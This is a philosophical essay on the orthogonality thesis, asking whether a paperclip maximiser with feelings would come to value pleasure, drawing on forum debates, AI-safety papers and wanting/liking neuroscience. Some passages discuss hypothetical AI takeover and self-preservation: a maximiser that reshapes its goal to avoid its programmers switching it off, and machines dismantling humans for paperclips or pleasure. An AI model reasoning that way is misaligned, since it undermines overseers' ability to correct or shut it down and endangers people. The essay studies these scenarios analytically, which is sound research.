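The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, a machine could learn every fact about pleasure without being moved to pursue it. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* describes Bostrom's thesis as a narrower analogue of Hume's claim that reason and morality are independent. But Bostrom's thesis could hold even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, because a strong enough desire for paperclips might outweigh them, or an intelligent machine might never acquire them. Bostrom also suggests that a machine might be too alien to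 have anything like beliefs or desires. This is a weaker defence of his thesis, because it is hard to see how such a machine could have a goal.

### What a paperclip maximiser could fail to understand

David Pearce, a philosopher who campaigns for the abolition of suffering, argued with Yudkowsky about this in 2013, in the comments under a LessWrong introduction to decision theory. They first disagreed about how to build a paperclip maximiser. Pearce imagined using electrodes, conditioning and indoctrination to make a creature with feelings fanatical about paperclips. Yudkowsky replied that a designer could skip all this and instead write a program that accurately predicts how many paperclips each action would lead to, then connect those predictions to whatever moves the machine.

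Pearce doubted that such a machine would deserve to be called superintelligent. He argued that bliss and agony are part of the natural world, so a mind that has never grasped them is missing something fundamental. He thought a machine that did grasp them would revise its goal, because anyone who isn't deeply disturbed by torture "simply hasn't understood it". He compared it to an inventor working on a perpetual motion machine, who would stop once they understood the second law of thermodynamics.

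The comparison doesn't work because the inventor stops when the law shows that he can't get what he wants, whereas facts about agony don't show that paperclips are impossible to get. Another commenter suggested comparing the machine to a microchip designer who knows nothing about Cubist painting but could learn about it if someone paid her. The knowledge would give her no reason to stop designing chips.

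Yudkowsky's main reply was that understanding something means representing it accurately enough to narrow down how the world might be, and so to predict it. A paperclip maximiser could know how Pearce's brain represents happiness, how much Pearce would give up for it, and why he finds it so hard to put into words. Nothing about happiness would surprise it, although it had never been happy. Yudkowsky thought happiness seems compelling because the feeling encodes an instruction to pursue it, which the brain can't recognise as an instruction. When we imagine another mind knowing happiness, we follow the instruction ourselves and assume the other mind must follow it too.

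Someone else answered Pearce with a parody, saying that anyone who doesn't want to maximise paperclips simply hasn't understood their appeal. The parody has a serious argument behind it. If paperclips felt as compellingly wonderful to some creature as bliss feels to us, and if fully knowing a feeling means being moved by it, then any human who fully understood this creature would have to start making paperclips.

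Pearce's best reply is that the creature is feeling pleasure, and that pleasure compels us whatever it is about. Understanding the creature would then move us to value its enjoyment, but not its paperclips. He did suspect that nature has only one scale of felt value. As evidence, he said that masochists stop enjoying pain if a drug blocks the opioids their bodies release. The reply answers the parody, but he must still explain why knowing about pleasure should make every mind want more of it.

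A commenter also raised a fair objection to Yudkowsky's definition of understanding, asking whether a machine that can predict how an animal responds to injury thereby knows that pain hurts. Perhaps it doesn't, and knowing what pain is like is a further kind of knowledge. Even so, Pearce would still have to show that a mind can't have this knowledge without feeling pain or something like it, and that the feeling would change what the whole mind aims at.

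A paperclip maximiser might contain suffering without caring about it. If it predicted people by simulating them in detail, the simulated people might feel pain. Yudkowsky thought this quite likely, though a simplified model could sometimes make the same predictions without the feeling. But the suffering part would not control the machine's actions. Another commenter compared the machine to a thrown rock with "suffering is wrong" painted on it, which would still hit anyone in its path.

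The rock is a poor model of the pleasure-guided agent, whose feelings do control its actions. Yudkowsky briefly considered a closer one, a version of Clippy (the forum's name for the paperclip maximiser) that had pleasure and pain. He thought that even this Clippy would not be moved by facts about its own happiness, because "it's not out to feel happy, it's out to make paperclips". This is essentially nshepperd's verdict, but Yudkowsky gave little argument for it here.

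The dispute over orthogonality involves three separate claims. The first is that an agent with feelings can have any goal, which Pearce denies. The second is that all motivation must be felt, which would rule out an agent that calculates without feeling. The third is that pleasure gives every rational agent a reason to pursue it.

### Can an agent with feelings have any goal?

The pleasure-guided agent already knows pleasure, because it feels some whenever it considers making paperclips. Pearce could reply that it has known only mild pleasures. But if it tried an hour of the bliss that rewiring would bring, it would know exactly what it would be giving up, and by definition it would still build factory A.

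Pearce could fairly object that this just repeats the definition. People who remember bliss are usually attracted by the prospect of more, and perhaps any mind with feelings would be. Suppose each unit of pleasure that the machine expects later adds w to how good an option feels now. Factory A, with 2 units of later pleasure, then feels like 10 + 2w, and rewiring, with 100, feels like 100w. Even a slight attraction to bliss would then be enough to make the machine rewire itself, since it does so if w is more than 10/98, or about 0.1.

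But the result depends on how many paperclips are at stake. A factory that made a million paperclips would feel like 10,000 + 2w, and w would have to be more than about 102 before the machine preferred bliss. Any w above zero gives the machine a second goal, so it is no longer strictly a paperclip maximiser, but it may still choose paperclips nearly every time. Pearce needs to show that w can never be zero to rule out a paperclip maximiser with feelings, and that w is always large to establish that the machine would always choose bliss.

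Two of Pearce's own remarks make this harder to believe. He said that drugs can produce bliss without desire if they stimulate the brain's opioid system while its dopamine system is inactive. Yudkowsky replied that a person who has had such bliss will want it again once the drug wears off. That is probably true of humans, but it depends on how their memories affect them, and a different mind might not be affected that way. Pearce also said that we could make people much happier while leaving most or all of their values intact, including the belief that some things matter more than happiness. If so, a mind can know great pleasure and still aim at something other than pleasure.

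Agony is a harder case. Pearce thought a paperclip maximiser in unbearable agony would stop what it was doing, and it might. But people who betray their friends under torture may love them throughout, and a machine in agony might likewise keep its goal while losing the ability to act on it. If it calmly gave up paperclips in advance to avoid agony that would not have affected its future output, that would be much better evidence that it wanted relief for its own sake.

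### Must all motivation be felt?

One commenter in the 2013 exchange suspected that pleasure and pain must arise in any mind with something like a utility function. The commenter argued that evolution selected only for behaviour that helped creatures survive and reproduce, yet those creatures have feelings, so perhaps feelings come automatically with motivation. Another commenter replied that by this reasoning we should expect humanoid robots to have toenails. The first commenter also conceded that a motive might come with some other feeling, such as jealousy.

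Recent work hasn't settled the matter. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) considers philosophical zombies, imaginary beings physically identical to us that experience nothing. If such beings are conceivable, then reasoning about morality and reflecting on one's aims do not logically require experience. The paper grants that opponents may still deny that a zombie would be a true moral subject, and that observation alone could not prove them wrong. Zombies also bear only on what is logically possible. Motivation might still always come with feeling as a law of nature, just as unlike charges always attract.

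We also can't use an AI system that pursues goals as a counterexample without knowing that it feels nothing. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), experts disagree about whether current AI systems are conscious, and even about what consciousness depends on.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) traces both feelings and goals to the needs of living things. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself or it dies, and evolution has given it internal substitutes for natural selection. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it. Language models don't have to keep themselves alive, so Heylighen concludes that they have neither feelings nor goals of their own. This evolutionary account may explain why animals have felt motives, but it doesn't show that every motive must be felt, since a sorting machine could reject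 the same berries with a chemical sensor.

Heylighen also denies that the orthogonality thesis applies to language models, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge. Heylighen argues that an intelligence without values to determine what is relevant would face far more possibilities than it could ever compute. This is a good objection to the idea of a machine that tries to evaluate everything. But a machine could learn what people find relevant without sharing their aims, as a successful con artist does, and Bostrom's thesis requires only that such a machine is possible.

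Even if all motivation must be felt, this would not help Pearce much. Every paperclip maximiser would then have feelings about its options, as the pleasure-guided agent does, but we would still have to ask what it wanted. Pearce argued that no mind has direct access to paperclips, only to its representations of them, and he couldn't see how a representation could be rewarding without a pleasant feeling. Perhaps it couldn't, but the representation would still be of paperclips, and Moore's argument about the glass of port would apply to it.

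### Does pleasure give every agent a reason?

Moral realism is roughly the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants. Yudkowsky understood Pearce to hold a strong version, in which the value of happiness is a fact that would motivate any mind that knew it.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future experiences in the normal way, except those that fall on a Tuesday. He would rather suffer terribly on a Tuesday than have a slight pain on any other day. He knows what Tuesday's pain will be like, because when Tuesday comes he minds it as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be excellent at predicting and planning, and so highly intelligent in the sense the orthogonality thesis requires.

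The pleasure-guided agent is indifferent to its later pleasure on every day, as Parfit's man is to his on future Tuesdays. If Parfit is right that the man is irrational, the agent may be irrational too. That would be a criticism of its goal, but it would not show that the agent had a different one. Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence is the useful one for predicting what a powerful machine will do, because an irrational goal doesn't make the machine any worse at pursuing it. A critic might still complain that the definition makes the orthogonality thesis easy to defend.

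It also matters whose pleasure is supposed to provide the reason. Pearce regards our sense of being at the centre of the universe as an illusion. If he is right, and pleasure matters equally whoever feels it, then a converted paperclip maximiser would work for everyone's pleasure and might accept a miserable life to do so, unlike the pleasure-seeking agent, which cares only about its own.

### Uni's case for keeping only the liking

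In the comments on *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, Uni also argued that ethics should rest entirely on liking. nshepperd had called the liking an unnecessary step in Uni's account of choice. Uni replied that the liking is always necessary, while whatever people happen to like is "dispensable and replaceable". Uni compared a person who forgets this to someone who spends a lifetime earning millions and never has any fun with the money.

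For the pleasure-guided agent, this means paperclips don't really matter. Drawing pins would do just as well if the thought of them were equally pleasant, so on reflection the machine should pursue pleasure by whatever means it can.

But a part of a process can be constant without being the only part with value. Shoppers buy different goods and always pay, yet nobody concludes that paying is what makes shopping worthwhile. nshepperd's colour machine likewise always needs brightness. Uni could answer that pleasure is different because it is good to feel, and nshepperd agreed that it has value in itself. The argument then depends on pleasure being good rather than on which step can be replaced, and pleasure being good doesn't mean that nothing else is. nshepperd thought that people who accept pain for the sake of something better are not making a mistake.

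Uni accepted that pleasure can mislead us about its object. Fast food tastes better for us than it is, so Uni thought that our reward mechanism needs fixing. This makes sense for people if our enjoyment of food is supposed to guide us towards what is good for us. But the pleasure-guided agent's enjoyment is supposed to track paperclips, and it does. The agent would be misjudging factory A only if its present pleasure were meant to predict its later pleasure.

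Other commenters in the thread defended similar conclusions. One observed that people can want something by mistake, as a child may want to touch a fire, but can't like something by mistake. That may be true, but being certain that an experience is pleasant doesn't show that only pleasant experiences are worth having. Another asked why people should want things that don't make them happy just because their genes built them to. But our genes also built us to enjoy things, so if that origin discredits our other desires, it discredits pleasure too.

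A third commenter argued that conscious beings can't help valuing some of their own mental states, and saw no reason to care whether "arbitrary propositions" about the outside world are true. This is the most interesting of the three arguments because, if correct, it identifies something that every feeling creature already values. The pleasure-guided agent appears to be a counterexample, because it can't help being moved by the prospect of paperclips but doesn't care how it will feel later.

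If the machine rewired itself, it would presumably be very glad that it had. Someone in the thread suggested that this might give it a reason to agree now, because a rational mind shouldn't be able to foresee changing its opinion. If we know that tomorrow's evidence will convince us, we should be convinced today. Another commenter replied that we also know a meal will leave us less hungry, and this doesn't mean we should be less hungry before eating. The rule applies to beliefs, and rewiring would change the machine's preferences without giving it evidence about paperclips. Pearce would disagree, since he thinks that feeling bliss teaches us a fact about value. His view again depends on moral realism, which Uni's argument gives us no independent reason to accept.

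So even a hedonist who thinks that the pleasure-guided agent should want pleasure can agree that what it does want is paperclips.

### What it would take to change its mind

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, considers whether a paperclip maximiser might reason its way to abandoning its goal. Müller and Cannon had proposed that a superintelligent machine would be better than humans at ethical reasoning, as at everything else. It would therefore realise that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong, and adopt a better goal. Häggström accepts that the machine could reflect on its goal, but argues that it would have to judge any new goal by how many paperclips adopting it would produce. It would therefore usually keep its original goal, like the realistic agent in the formal models.

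Müller and Cannon complain that this lets the machine have some thoughts and arbitrarily forbids others. Häggström replies that being able to consider a claim is different from coming to believe it. For example, a more intelligent mind can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it is less likely to conclude that it is. If the machine takes "better" to mean "leading to more paperclips", it will judge many ethical claims false. If we explain that we mean "involving less suffering", it may agree with us and carry on as before.

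The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine couldn't rise above its narrow view. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a true paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that final goals can be stable, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

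The same problem arises if the pleasure-guided agent tries an hour of bliss and then chooses to rewire itself. We could say that its goal changed, or that it had partly wanted pleasure all along. The formula with w shows the difference. Suppose w was already 0.2, but the machine thought rewiring would give it only 5 units of pleasure, so Factory A felt like 10.4 and rewiring felt like 1. Once it learns that the real figure is 100, rewiring feels like 20, and it switches because it has learned a fact. If w was instead zero before the hour and 0.2 afterwards, its goal has changed. The machine makes the same final choice either way, so to tell which happened, we would have to know how it weighed pleasure before the hour.

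Häggström thinks morality would change a paperclip maximiser's goal only if three things were true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and is sceptical of it but doesn't rule it out. Pearce's view is a version of it in which the moral truth is about pleasure and pain.

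If all three were true, the results might be bad for us. Häggström recalls Bostrom's suggestion that a machine convinced that only pleasure has value might turn all available matter into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are very unlikely to be the best design for this, so the machine would dismantle us. As a compromise, Bostrom proposed leaving the Milky Way to humanity and using almost everything else to produce pleasure.

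There are also possibilities between Pearce's view and Bostrom's. Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with the idea of treating a machine's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals. Such a path could end almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, whereas every path ends at the same goal if the Tall Order is true. But there might instead be a few possible endpoints, so that a machine's starting goal would influence its final goal without fully determining it.

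### When others can see the goal

A paperclip maximiser might also change its goal under pressure from others. Häggström imagines a more powerful machine that can read the maximiser's code and orders it to start caring about ecosystems. The machine threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it comes across if the maximiser refuses, but promises to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden, if it obeys. The maximiser works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it gives up its goal.

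In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) set out when a machine is likely to change its own goal. The machine must expect the change to serve its present goal, it must care how others will treat it, and they must be able to see its goal at least partly. In their main story, a paperclip maximiser fears that its programmers will switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it was safe. So it visibly rewrites its utility function to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips. As a result, it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips when it later becomes powerful enough to do so.

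These cases don't refute the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom stated it, and his paper already lists social pressure among the reasons an agent might change its goal. Miller and colleagues distinguish a strong thesis, that almost any intelligence and goal can go together in any environment, from a weak one, that each pair can go together in some environment. They claim counterexamples only to the strong thesis. A machine without rivals has no social reason to change its goal. But if many equally advanced machines are fighting to survive, each may have to keep giving up a little more of its original goal to become a better ally, until the survivors have almost the same goal.

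A series of sensible goal changes can end badly. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a drawing-pin maximiser become allies and agree to value both products equally. They then meet a third machine that wants as many drawing pins and as few paperclips as possible, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Under their shared goal, the extra drawing pins outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The original paperclip maximiser now wants to get rid of paperclips. It could have guarded against this during the first change by ruling out any later change that would be worse by its original goal, but its ally might then have trusted it less.

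A commenter in the 2013 exchange suggested that a paperclip maximiser living among stronger humans might make itself able to feel joy and pain about paperclips, so that people would respect it more. The calculating agent would then have become something like the pleasure-guided agent in order to make more paperclips, and its terminal goal would be unchanged. If its neighbours trusted only machines that valued pleasure for its own sake, and could check, it might have to acquire that desire for the sake of paperclips, much as Sidgwick's player acquires a desire to win for the sake of pleasure.

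## Experiments on brains and animals

Animals may choose in a way similar to a paperclip maximiser that runs on pleasure, so experiments on them can help show whether pleasure selects an animal's actions, trains its goals, or is itself the animal's goal. Much of this work concerns the difference between what neuroscientists call wanting, the pull towards a reward, and liking, the pleasure taken in it. The two have partly separate mechanisms in the brain.

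In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), the psychologist Kent Berridge, who helped discover the difference between wanting and liking, recalls believing until the late 1980s that the two necessarily went together. Most researchers then thought that dopamine, a chemical that neurons use to signal to one another, produced the pleasure of food, drugs and sex. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2025), a review by Terry Robinson and Berridge, explains why that idea fits addiction badly. Repeated drug use can make the brain's dopamine system more sensitive. If dopamine produced pleasure, addicts would then enjoy their drugs more and more and could get by on smaller doses, but that isn't what happens in addiction.

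### Mice that work harder for the same sweetness

Researchers study liking in animals by filming their faces. Rats and mice stick out their tongues and lick their paws after a pleasant taste, and gape and shake their heads after a nasty one. Human babies make similar faces. These reactions show fairly directly how an animal's brain has evaluated a taste, but they can't prove that the animal consciously feels anything.

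*Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (Peciña et al., 2003) used this method on mice with a mutation that gave them only a tenth of the usual amount of a protein that clears dopamine away after neurons release it. As a result, they had about 70% more dopamine between their cells. The experiment began with twelve mutants and twelve ordinary mice. They learned to run down an alley, eventually 75 centimetres long, to a piece of sweet breakfast cereal.

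During training, the mutants ran no faster but reached the cereal sooner because they paused and turned back less often. On average, they paused 1.3 times per trial, compared with 15.2 for the ordinary mice, and turned back 2.5 times, compared with 12.5.

The researchers then gave the mice sugar water of three strengths and counted their reactions in the five seconds after each bout of drinking. The mice as a group reacted more positively to the sweetest solution than to the weakest, so the measure could detect differences in liking. But the mutants showed no more liking than the ordinary mice, and at the highest strength they showed less.

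Extra dopamine may have made the mutants learn the task faster rather than want the cereal more, since the ordinary mice caught up after more practice. Peciña and colleagues leave that question open. A mutation present from birth can also change a brain in many unintended ways. The mutants were fragile, as three of them died when the researchers first withheld food for 22 hours at a time.

Experiments on animals without dopamine also suggest that wanting a reward is separate from liking it. Berridge and Robinson (1998) reported normal liking reactions in rats that had lost their dopamine. *Dopamine in the Brain*, a review, describes mice that could not make dopamine and hardly sought food. When researchers gave them caffeine to get them moving, the mice learned where to find food in a T-shaped maze. The next day, after a drug had restored their dopamine, they showed what they had learned.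 The experimenters concluded that mice need dopamine to seek rewards, but not to like them or learn about them.

People can rate their wanting and liking directly. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (Rolls, 2025), drugs that block dopamine and diets that lower it make people want less of a food or drug, but do not change their ratings of how much they like it.

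Researchers still disagree about what dopamine adds. *Putting desire on a budget* (2012) argues that it changes how much effort an animal will spend, not which food the animal prefers. Raising or lowering dopamine doesn't alter an animal's preferences when food is free, but an animal with more dopamine is more willing to work for the better food. If this is right, extra dopamine makes an animal pursue its existing goals harder without giving it new ones. A machine with a similar mechanism might work harder at building factory A, but it would still rank the factories in the same order.

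### Salt that rats had never enjoyed

The mice already knew and liked sweet food, but other researchers have tested whether an animal can be drawn to something it has only ever found disgusting. In *Dynamic Computation of Incentive Salience*, Tindell, Smith and colleagues (2009) taught rats to associate a signal with an unpleasantly salty taste, then made them salt-deficient for the first time in their lives. Recordings from neurons in the rats' reward circuits suggested that the signal became attractive at once, before the rats had ever enjoyed the salt.

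In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested whether the rats' behaviour changed too. They trained twelve rats with metal levers that slid briefly into the cage. One lever appeared just before a tube squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. Another appeared before sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats soon learned to nibble the sugar lever and turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

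After at least 50 pairings, the researchers gave the rats injections that mimic a severe lack of salt. The next day they presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The rats rushed to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. They treated the other two levers much as before. Most of the attraction had gone several days later, when their bodies had recovered.

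Mike Robinson and Berridge explain this with an equation from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. In simplified form, the pull of a signal is

V = r + log κ + γV′

Here r is the value the animal has learned to associate with the signal, κ reflects the present state of its body and brain, and γV′ is the discounted value of whatever may come later. In the rat's training state, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so only the learned value counts. If r is −2 and nothing comes later, the rat avoids the lever. If a lack of salt then raises κ to 20, whose natural logarithm is about 3, the pull becomes +1 and the rat approaches the lever without having learned anything new about salt.

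The pleasure-trained agent wants paperclips because it has enjoyed them, but these rats wanted the salt without ever having enjoyed it. So past pleasure can't explain every want, even in a rat.

The rats may still have felt pleasure as they were drawn to the lever. Over 80% of them made liking faces at the salt lever, as though they could already taste something good, and Zhang and colleagues note that a lack of salt increases both wanting and liking for it. The experiment therefore separates wanting from remembered liking but not from present liking, and a rat moved by present pleasure would be an animal version of the pleasure-guided agent. The timing is slight evidence against that interpretation, because the rats approached the lever immediately but made most of these faces near the end of its appearance. However, the faces may have appeared some time after the pleasure began.

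### A rat that has to feel sick before it stops

Feeling has a clearer role in other experiments. Garson describes one by the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson, in which a rat drinks sugar water and the experimenters make it ill a few hours later. The illness leaves the rat with an aversion to the taste, but it still seeks sugar water. When it drinks some again, it immediately feels sick and soon loses interest.

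Dickinson, who developed the theory with Bernard Balleine, thinks that the rat has two systems for controlling behaviour. One consists of reflexes, habits and learned associations, and is closely tied to the body's needs. The other represents goals and ways of reaching them. It is more flexible, but can easily lead the rat to pursue something harmful. Feeling connects the two systems. The first already contains the association between sugar and sickness, but this association can't change the rat's goal until the rat tastes the sugar and feels ill.

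This closely resembles the pleasure-trained agent. In the update rule from the formal models, each experience moves the strength of a desire halfway towards the pleasure that experience gives. If the rat's desire for sugar starts at 10 and the sickening drink gives a pleasure of −10, one drink lowers the desire to 0. The illness hours earlier isn't part of the calculation, because the rat didn't feel it while drinking.

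The result with the sick rat seems to contradict the result with the salt-starved one, which changed its behaviour without tasting anything first. Steven Byrnes, who writes about neuroscience and AI safety, discusses the puzzle in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024). Mike Robinson and Berridge suggest that the presence of a signal makes the difference, because the lever was in front of their rats and could itself become attractive. In earlier experiments, salt-starved rats that had to remember what an action had brought them did not work for salt until they had tasted it again. So the same animal may have both a pull that changes at once with the state of its body and goals that change only after it has felt the results.

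Garson concedes that Dickinson's work doesn't rule out that the rat is after pleasure, crediting the point to the philosopher Chandra Sripada. The rat may have sought sugar water only because it expected to enjoy it, and the second drink corrected that expectation. On this view, the rat stops drinking because it lost a false belief about sugar, whereas on Dickinson's it stops because it lost a desire for sugar. Garson prefers Dickinson's view partly because there are separate reasons to reject the claim that we ultimately want only pleasure.

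In a human subject, we could tell these views apart with the earlier test of persuasion. We would explain that the next drink will cause nausea and see whether the subject's desire for it disappears at once.

Pleasure might also have no effect on desires. Garson points out that dopamine could cause both pleasure and the strengthening of desires. Pleasure would then accompany the strengthening without contributing to it, as an engine's noise accompanies a car's movement. Garson thinks the evidence doesn't yet settle this, but accepts that finding pleasure has no such effect would undermine the theory that it maintains our ultimate desires.

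If pleasure does train us, wanting and liking could still occur separately in everyday life. The blogger Yvain suggests in *Wanting vs. Liking Revisited* (2011) that liking is how reinforcement feels from the inside, and wanting is how motivation feels. A beginner at golf may spend most of each round angry with himself, but an occasional good hole is enough to bring him back. Someone who has always eaten popcorn at the cinema may crave it there but never think of it in a car showroom. Yvain acknowledges that researchers don't usually explain the difference this way. The explanation works well for the golfer, but not for rats that wanted a lever linked to salt before it had ever brought them anything pleasant.

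### Does separate machinery mean separate desires?

The argument between Uni and nshepperd started with a 2011 post by Muehlhauser. He cited evidence that wanting and liking are separate, including the experiments on the mice and the salt-starved rats, and concluded that neuroscience had confirmed that "we desire more than pleasure".

The conclusion may be true, but it doesn't follow from the two mechanisms being separate. The pleasure-seeking agent also needs one part that forecasts pleasure and another that feels it. Suppose a fault made it forecast twice as much pleasure from every paperclip. Like the mutant mice, it would work harder for paperclips without enjoying them more, but it would still want only pleasure.

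The mouse experiment doesn't rule out the pleasure-guided agent either. The agent's pleasure comes from thinking about an option, but the researchers measured how the mice reacted to sugar they had just drunk. The mutants may have taken unusual pleasure in the thought of cereal while they waited for the door to open, but nobody measured this.

The word "wanting" is also ambiguous, which is why Berridge puts it in quotation marks. Ordinary wanting involves an explicit goal, but the kind that dopamine produces need not (Berridge, 2009, *'Liking' and 'wanting' food rewards*). *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* quotes the same warning from Berridge's group. A hedonist could therefore say that our real goals all concern pleasure and that dopamine sometimes drives us towards other things, as someone who can't stop eating crisps may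 feel.

Muehlhauser's case would be much stronger with an example of a person who was strongly drawn to something but expected no pleasure from it. Berridge and Aldridge make this requirement precise using terms from Kahneman and colleagues. Besides the decision utility and experienced utility described earlier, an outcome has remembered utility, which is how good it seemed in the past, and predicted utility, which is how good we expect it to be. The salt lever had terrible remembered utility and suddenly acquired high decision utility. To refute the hedonist, however, decision utility has to exceed predicted utility, and a rat can't tell us how good it expects an outcome to be.

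People can tell us whether they expect pleasure, but Garson found no documented case of a person wanting something without expecting to enjoy it at all. Garson had checked with Berridge, who was more likely than almost anyone to know of one. A determined hedonist can point to whatever little pleasure even addicts and the Parkinson's patients expect.

This defence gets less convincing as the gap grows. If somebody has taken a drug hundreds of times, has got less and less pleasure from it and says so, the hedonist has to suppose that some hidden part of them keeps predicting great pleasure that never comes, which is much like Uni's remark about the subconscious. That's possible, but people normally learn from hundreds of disappointments. It's more plausible that dopamine strengthens the desire for the drug regardless of how much pleasure the person expects.

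We should be careful about generalising from addicts and mutants to everyone else. Rolls thinks that wanting normally follows a thing's reward value, and that the exceptions often involve illness or artificial interference with dopamine. The same caution applies to the pleasure-guided agent that someone has tampered with. Its switch to drawing pins would show that pleasure had been selecting its actions all along, but not that it had wanted drawing pins before the tampering.

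The experiments refute a simpler form of hedonism, in which the strength of a desire always matches the pleasure its object gives. Uni's view instead concerned the pleasure of a thought. Testing it would require measuring an animal's pleasure at the moment of choice and then changing that pleasure without changing anything else.

### Would evolution have used pleasure to make parents care?

Since laboratory experiments do not rule out the pleasure-seeking interpretation, some philosophers have tried to settle the question by asking which kind of mind was more likely to evolve. Garson describes one such argument, by Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson. Natural selection has made parents care for their children, and it could have done this by giving them either an ultimate desire for their children's welfare, or an ultimate desire for their own pleasure together with a tendency to enjoy looking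 after children.

Sober and Wilson compare a parent who cares about a child directly with one who cares only for the sake of pleasure. Both designs were equally available to evolution, because both need only a mind with beliefs and desires. Both also use about the same amount of energy, since representing a child eating ice cream takes no more effort than representing oneself eating it. But direct concern is more reliable. A parent who cares only for the sake of pleasure will stop if caring is no longer pleasant, or no longer seems so, and caring for a baby at night is often unpleasant. Direct concern is therefore more likely to have evolved.

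Stich objected that evolution doesn't always produce the better design. Garson accepts this, but says the argument was meant as evidence, not proof. Stich's more serious objection was that the pleasure-seeking parent described earlier, whose belief is unshakeable, would be as reliable as a loving one.

Garson replies that the unshakeable parent would be slightly less reliable than a loving parent. A loving parent needs only the desire for the child's welfare, while the unshakeable parent needs a desire for pleasure and a stubborn belief connecting pleasure with the child, and a mutation might prevent that belief from developing. If each part develops properly in 99% of parents, independently of the others, the loving design works in 99% of parents and the unshakeable design in about 98%. Garson notes that even a small advantage can matter over many generations.

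This reply is weaker than it looks, because evolution rarely starts from nothing. Suppose our ancestors already sought pleasure, which kept them fed and warm. To make them good parents, evolution had to add only one part, either a new desire for their children's welfare or a new belief about pleasure. If the old desire for pleasure failed to develop, the animal might well starve before it had any children. The comparison then depends on whether a belief that resists change is harder to build than a new desire, which we can't learn by counting parts.

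The argument is more persuasive against an ordinary pleasure-seeker, whose beliefs change with the evidence. After a month of broken sleep, a parent like this would struggle to keep believing that caring for a baby brings pleasure, but most real parents carry on.

Garson doesn't think the same argument works against the idea that pleasure trains our desires. Sober and Wilson could assume that their two designs use the same amount of energy because the designs differ only in what the parent wants. A mind that uses pleasure to maintain its desires may need different machinery from one that maintains them in some other way, and we don't know which would use less energy.

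### Choosing among thoughts

Byrnes has proposed an account of the brain in which selection and training depend on different signals. In the introduction to a series of posts on valence, Byrnes (2023) describes having the thought "I could open the window right now". A person who thinks this sometimes opens the window and sometimes doesn't, and Byrnes suggests that a brain signal he calls valence makes the difference. If the signal is positive, the thought stays and may lead to action. If it is negative, the brain drops the thought and comes up with another. In the second post, Byrnes (2023) treats valence as central to what people desire, prefer and value.

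Valence does nearly the same job as pleasure does in nshepperd's program, but Byrnes considers valence closer to wanting than to liking. He describes pleasure as a separate signal that plays a large part in how the brain calculates valence. He is less confident about this part, and gave perhaps a 30% chance that within a year or two he would think it importantly wrong.

If Byrnes is right, a person is more like nshepperd's other machine, which picks the brightest colour, than like the pleasure-guided agent. Pleasure would help to decide how bright each colour should be. This would explain how the mutant mice could be keener on cereal without enjoying sugar more, since a change in dopamine might affect valence without affecting pleasure. But Byrnes's account is a theory, and the mouse experiment wasn't designed to test it.

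A brain of this kind would also be an imperfect maximiser. It judges thoughts as they come up, much like the machine that accepted the first option that felt better than a fixed standard, so its choices could depend on which thought came first. Because it judges all sorts of thoughts and not only plans, a pleasant daydream could hold its attention for as long as a good plan.

A thought's valence doesn't determine what the thought is about. Someone might open the window because the baby is too hot, or because they would enjoy the breeze. Either thought could have positive valence, so a brain that acted on thoughts with positive valence could sometimes pursue pleasure and sometimes other things.

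## Surveys and experiments on human choice

Unlike rats, people can say how good they expect an option to be, and they can consider options that no laboratory could offer. The best known of these comes from *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974), which asks readers to imagine a device that stimulates the brain so that a person floating in a tank seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. Users pick two years of experiences at a time, and while inside they believe the experiences are really happening. Nobody needs to stay outside to look after others, because everyone can plug in. In Nozick's 1989 version, people decide once, for the rest of their lives.

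Nozick expected most people to refuse, and concluded that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside. We want to write the novel, not just have the experience of writing it. He also described a man who enjoys the love of his children and the admiration of his critics without knowing that they are all pretending. The man enjoys feeling loved, but he wants his children to love him.

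The pleasure-seeking agent would enter the machine, which is much like the earlier offer of rewiring. The calculating agent and the pleasure-guided agent would stay out because the machine makes no paperclips, and so would the pleasure-trained agent as long as it still wanted paperclips. So if someone refuses for Nozick's reasons, we can rule out pure pleasure-seeking, but we can't tell which of the other three agents the person resembles.

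Nozick also imagined a "result machine" that would bring about in the world whatever results a person would have produced. A paperclip maximiser would use the machine if doing so produced at least as many paperclips. Nozick found the machine disturbing because it would live our lives for us. If most people agree with him, they differ from a paperclip maximiser because they care who produces the results as well as what the results are.

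### Yudkowsky's pill

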